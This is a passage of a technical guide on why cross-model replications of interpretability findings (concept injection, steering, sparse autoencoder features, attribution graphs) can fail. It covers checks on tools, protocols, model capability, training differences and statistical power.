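A replication can find nothing, or only a weak effect, for reasons that have little to do with how the new model works. The tool may be faulty, the experiment may differ from the original in an important way, the model may be unable to do the task, or the test may be too small. It makes sense to rule these out, starting with the quickest checks, before concluding that the two models work differently.

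### Step 1: Check the tool on the new model

One way to check a dictionary is to measure its L0 and the share of variance it explains on the text used in the experiment, then compare both with published figures for a similar dictionary. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) reports 81–87% of variance explained for dictionaries with 128 active features on four base models with about 1 billion parameters each. Someone who gets 40% from a similar dictionary has probably loaded the wrong layer or scaled the activations incorrectly.

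For an attribution graph, the measures to check are the replacement score and the share of influence from error nodes. Both depend on the prompt, so it helps to compare them with their values on a prompt that is known to work. On Gemma 2 2B, the Dallas prompt is a good choice because Hanna and colleagues published both the graph and the effect of swapping Texas for California. If the Dallas prompt fails too, the fault is in the setup. If it works but error nodes have a much larger share of influence on the new prompt, the transcoder probably lacks features for that kind of text.

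An easy known result of this kind is a positive control, and other methods need one too. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) provides a good candidate for tools that examine attention: induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. These heads appear in models of many sizes, so a tool that can't find any is probably faulty.

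For concept injection, Macar and colleagues start the model's answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about" and let the model finish. If it still can't name the concept, the direction, strength or code is probably wrong. The failed replication on Llama 3.1 405B passed an informal version of this test, because Llama named the concept at high strengths, though in the middle of gibberish.

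Readable feature labels are not a positive control. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which dictionaries for untrained models with random parameters also received plausible labels.

### Step 2: Match the protocol

The strength of an intervention is easy to get wrong, because the typical length of an activation vector varies enormously between models. Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, measured it halfway through four chat models. The last column shows how a steering vector of length 10 would compare:

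| Model | Typical length | A vector of length 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 106% |
| Mistral 7B | 10.4 | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 267.1 | 4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 403.3 | 2% |

Changing activations by the same amount might severely disrupt Llama but have no visible effect on Gemma. Expressing the size of the change as a fraction of the typical length of each model's activation vectors removes much of this problem.

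Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) show in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* how unscaled steering strengths can mislead. With a fixed layer and strength, steering towards concepts such as Paris seemed to work better in larger Qwen3 models. They then scaled the strength to the activations and searched for the best layer and strength in each model. Steering now worked at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with no significant trend with size, though the data didn't rule out a moderate one.

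Setting the steering strength relative to the length of a model's activations is only a starting point. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) describes a model whose activation vectors have lengths of about 244 to 391, while the average difference between emotional and neutral examples has a length of only 33 to 59. A steering vector as long as the activations would be about seven times as long as that difference. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), strengths scaled to the activations worked at layer 22 of a 2-billion-parameter model but made its output incoherent at layer 24, where the activations were 2.5 times as long. A replication should therefore try a range of strengths and report them relative to both the activations and the average difference between the two sets of examples.

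A comparison between models should also search for the best layer in each one. Lindsey found that concept injection worked best about two-thirds of the way through Claude. When Wu and colleagues steered five Qwen3 models at that depth, the share of concepts that passed their controls varied between 25% and 88% with no clear pattern. When they searched for the best layer, they chose one about 80% of the way through each model, and the share was 71–100%, though this test also used more concepts. They chose the settings on some concepts and measured the effect on others to avoid inflating the result.

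A token position used in one model may not have an exact match in another. Lindsey takes each concept's direction from the colon in "Assistant:", but Llama's chat format has a different token just before the answer. Some tokenisers merge a line break with neighbouring characters, so Sinii and Balagansky counted any predicted token that contains a line break. The number of tokens the intervention covers also matters. Bhandari and Wade found that steering only the last token left scores on the multiple-choice test MMLU unchanged at every strength, while steering all the tokens lowered the score from 80% to 36%.

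The effects of small changes to the prompt can look like differences between models. Macar and colleagues tried seven versions of the injection prompt on Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B. Requiring a rigid answer format suppressed detection in Gemma but not in Qwen.

Outsiders often have to run large models at reduced numerical precision. This seems to change steering directions only slightly. Bhandari and Wade found a cosine similarity of at least 0.989 between directions from 8-bit and 16-bit versions of the same model, and at least 0.945 for 4-bit versions. But even without any steering, the 4-bit version of Mistral solved 36.5% of a set of maths problems, compared with 54.5% at 16 bits. They did not test the 8-bit floating-point format used in the Llama 3.1 405B replication. Running a smaller Llama model in both that format and 16 bits would check its effect with little compute.

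Individual features may be more fragile than steering directions. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) warns that how well a compressed model predicts text may not reveal damage to its features. It's safer to compare the feature activations directly.

Results can vary slightly even without compression. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that changing the batch size or the number of processors can change a model's answers at a common 16-bit precision, even when the model always picks the most likely token. This variation is enough to explain a difference of one or two answers.

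The scoring also needs to match. Researchers should use the original judge and its instructions if they are available, and read some of the answers. Bhandari and Wade had to rescore their maths results after finding a fault in the program that extracted the final numbers.

Some settings will be impossible to match, because papers on Claude usually leave out details such as the number of layers. It helps to list the missing settings and search a range of values for each. For example, "about two-thirds of the way through" could mean anything from layer 76 to layer 92 of Llama 3.1 405B's 126 layers. Searching that range would still have missed layer 30, where Lederman and Mahowald had their best results.

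### Step 3: Check that the model can do the task

If a model can't do a task, failing to find the usual circuit for it says little about models that can. Sinii and Balagansky therefore began by measuring how often each model predicts a line break in the right place:

| Models | Correct line breaks |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, small to XL | 12.3–19.7% |
| Pythia 160M | 36.1% |
| Pythia 410M | 63.8% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 39.0% |
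| Qwen3, 1.7B and larger | 60.7–67.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 63.9–75.1% |
| Gemma 2 | 71.1–78.1% |

GPT-2's weak representation of the character count is therefore no evidence against the counting mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Accuracy can hide partial ability, because a model may often rank the right answer second. Sinii and Balagansky also measured the total probability each model gave to a line break where one was due. The GPT-2 models gave it only 5–10%, compared with 39% for Pythia 410M, so GPT-2 really is weak at this task.

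A model can also represent something without using it well. Pythia 160M predicts far fewer line breaks than Pythia 410M, but a linear probe reads the character count slightly better from the smaller model's activations than from the larger one's. The smaller model may fail at a later step, such as comparing the count with the line width. A researcher who tested only its behaviour would wrongly conclude that it doesn't represent the count. Similarly, the small Qwen3 models that always wrote "a" did represent the right noun.

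### Step 4: Separate size from training

GPT-2 XL predicts line breaks far worse than Pythia 410M, although it has nearly four times as many parameters, so its size can't be the problem. Sinii and Balagansky suggest that training data is the cause but did not test this, and the two families also differ in design and tokeniser. One test would be to fine-tune GPT-2 XL on text with fixed line lengths. If it quickly caught up with Pythia, its design would not be the obstacle.

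Researchers can test the effect of size by comparing several models from one family. Pythia is well suited to this because its developers trained every size on the same data. Its jump from 36.1% to 63.8% between 160 million and 410 million parameters is good evidence that size matters in that range. The Qwen3 models are less suitable because, as Wu and colleagues point out, they come from separate training runs, which may differ in data and methods as well as size.

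Models can also differ by chance. Trott looked for attention heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia, using nine versions of each size that differed only in their random starting values. These heads formed at a similar point in training, after about 2 billion tokens, but in the smallest size they appeared in layer 3 in some versions and layer 4 in others. Finding a circuit in a different layer in Llama than in another model is therefore weak evidence that the two models use different mechanisms.

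Comparing the base and chat versions of one model, or snapshots from between the stages of post-training, can show the effect of post-training. Macar and colleagues found that OLMo 3.1 32B could detect injected concepts only from the DPO stage onwards. They then retrained the snapshot from before that stage in several ways on 5,000 pairs of answers. After ordinary DPO, the detection rate was 14.4 percentage points higher than the false-alarm rate. When they shuffled the pairs, the difference was only 0.6 points, and when they trained the model to imitate the preferred answers, it was −13.5. The model's size and pretraining were the same each time, so only the post-training can explain the differences.

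Comparing models of similar size from different families shows how general a finding is, but it can't show why the models differ, because their data, design and post-training all differ at once.

A difference in results between Claude and Llama could come from their base models or their post-training, and Claude's size is also unknown. The "helpful-only" versions of Claude that Lindsey tested share a base model with the released versions, so a difference between those two must come from post-training, though only Anthropic's staff can run that comparison.

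### Step 5: Ask whether the test could have missed the effect

Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named an injected concept about 20% of the time. If another model had the same success rate, the probability of seeing no successes in 20 trials would be

0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012, or 1.2%.

Twenty trials are therefore enough to notice an effect of that size, but not a much smaller one. If the true success rate were 5%, twenty trials would produce no successes 36% of the time.

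The replication on Llama 3.1 405B had no successes in 400 trials. If every trial had the same chance of success, a rate above about 0.75% would be unlikely, because 0.9925⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. But this limit applies to the average rate across all 400 trials. There were only 20 trials for each combination of two concepts, five strengths and two versions of the prompt. For any one combination, the same calculation rules out only rates above about 14%.

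The small number of concepts is a bigger problem. Lindsey's 20% is an average over 50 concepts. Claude might notice each concept one time in five, or it might always notice 10 of them and never the other 40. In the second case, the probability that two randomly chosen concepts would both be ones it never notices is

40/50 × 39/49 ≈ 0.64.

More trials with those two concepts would never produce a success. The truth is probably somewhere in between. Macar and colleagues divided 500 concepts into 242 that Gemma 3 27B detected fairly often and 258 that it didn't. The average detection rate was 66% in the first group and 9% in the second. Both concepts in the Llama test had worked in Claude, but they may still be hard for Llama.

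It's better to spread the trials over many concepts. With 50 randomly chosen concepts and one trial each at a suitable setting, if the true success rate were 20%, every trial would fail only about 14 times in a million. This holds whether Claude-like success comes from a few easy concepts or is equally likely for all of them.

The setting still has to be suitable. Lederman and Mahowald found a 0.7% rate of correct naming in Llama's later layers. At that rate, 400 trials would produce no successes about 6% of the time, and more often with a stricter judge, so the zero is compatible with their results.

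A strict definition of success can also hide an effect. Lindsey's test requires a response to meet four criteria, so a model that detects every injection but never names the concept would score zero. Recording each criterion separately would avoid this.

The same caution applies when a result is weaker in one model but not zero. If one model succeeds in 10 of 50 trials and another in 5 of 50, chance alone could easily explain the difference.

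### How similar features are across models

If a result still differs after these checks, the models may really work differently. Before concluding this from a missing feature, it helps to know how often features differ between two dictionaries trained on the same model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries with 131,000 features on one MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values. Just 30% of the features appeared in both.

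Gerasimov and colleagues found more agreement in GPT-2. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on the same layer, and an average feature had a close match in about 75% of the others. The two studies differ in model, dictionary size and location, so it's unclear why the rates are so far apart. Many of the features that reappeared nearly every time represented phrases or broader meanings, and they accounted for most of the reconstruction of the activations. Features that rarely reappeared often responded to punctuation or fragments of words.

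Even the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in each dictionary, which suggests that the dictionaries divided the same information differently. A researcher who can't find a Claude feature in Llama should therefore train a second Llama dictionary or probe for the concept before concluding that Llama lacks it.

There is also evidence of similarity between models. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) paired features that were active on the same tokens in different models and found that the relationships between features were similar across models. Ognev and colleagues trained a single dictionary for models from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but feature 500, for example, is meant to stand for the same concept in all four. The shared dictionary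 explained nearly as much variance as separate ones (80% against 83% on average), and clear feature labels from one model usually fitted the others.

The features' effects were less alike. Ognev and colleagues scored how each feature affected a model's output, and the scores for two models had an average correlation of only 0.48. Two models can therefore represent the same concept but use it differently. If steering the right feature gives a different result after a port, the models may really differ.

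These methods probably overstate the similarity, because their training rewards it. The shared dictionary has to use each feature to reconstruct several models, and *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) notes that ordinary crosscoders favour shared features for a similar reason. Similarity may also depend on the layer. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) rotated the activations of five models into a common space. This worked well at the final layer but not in the middle layers, where researchers run many steering and injection experiments.

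Nearly all of this evidence comes from small open models. Anthropic could test whether Claude fits the pattern by giving it an encoder and decoder for the shared dictionary. Ognev and colleagues did this for new open models without changing the dictionary or its labels.

### What a closed model can and can't show

Michaelov and colleagues argue that results from a closed model can be evidence that at least one system can do something, but outsiders can't reliably use them to work out why one system does better than another.

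Anthropic's published experiments avoid part of this problem, since its staff work on the model directly. But readers still can't connect a finding to Claude's size, data or post-training if Anthropic doesn't disclose them. A Claude paper can show that a language model can plan a rhyme, but it can't tell outsiders which other models should do so. The table lists what outsiders could observe for each possible cause of a difference, and what only the developer's staff could test:

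| Possible cause | Observation that would support it | Experiment for the developer's staff |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty tool or code | An easy known result also fails | Run the outsiders' code on the original model |
| Different settings | The effect appears at another layer, strength or precision, or with another prompt or judge | Repeat the original with the outsiders' settings |
| The model can't do the task | It does badly without any intervention | See whether the mechanism weakens in less capable versions |
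| Size | The effect grows with size in a family trained on the same data | Compare several sizes of the proprietary model, trained on the same data |
| Pretraining data | Extra training on the missing kind of text produces the effect | Retrain a small version without that text |
| Post-training | The base and chat versions differ | Post-train one base model in several ways |
| Too small a test | The effect appears with more trials or concepts | Measure the success rate for each concept separately |
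| A different mechanism | The model does the task, but interventions that work on the original have no effect | Test the open model's mechanism in the original |

Running the outsiders' code on the original model would often be the most useful of these experiments, because it tests the tool and the settings together. If the code from the Llama replication also found nothing in Claude Opus 4.1, the problem would be in the code or its settings. If it found the usual 20%, a difference between the models would be the more likely explanation.
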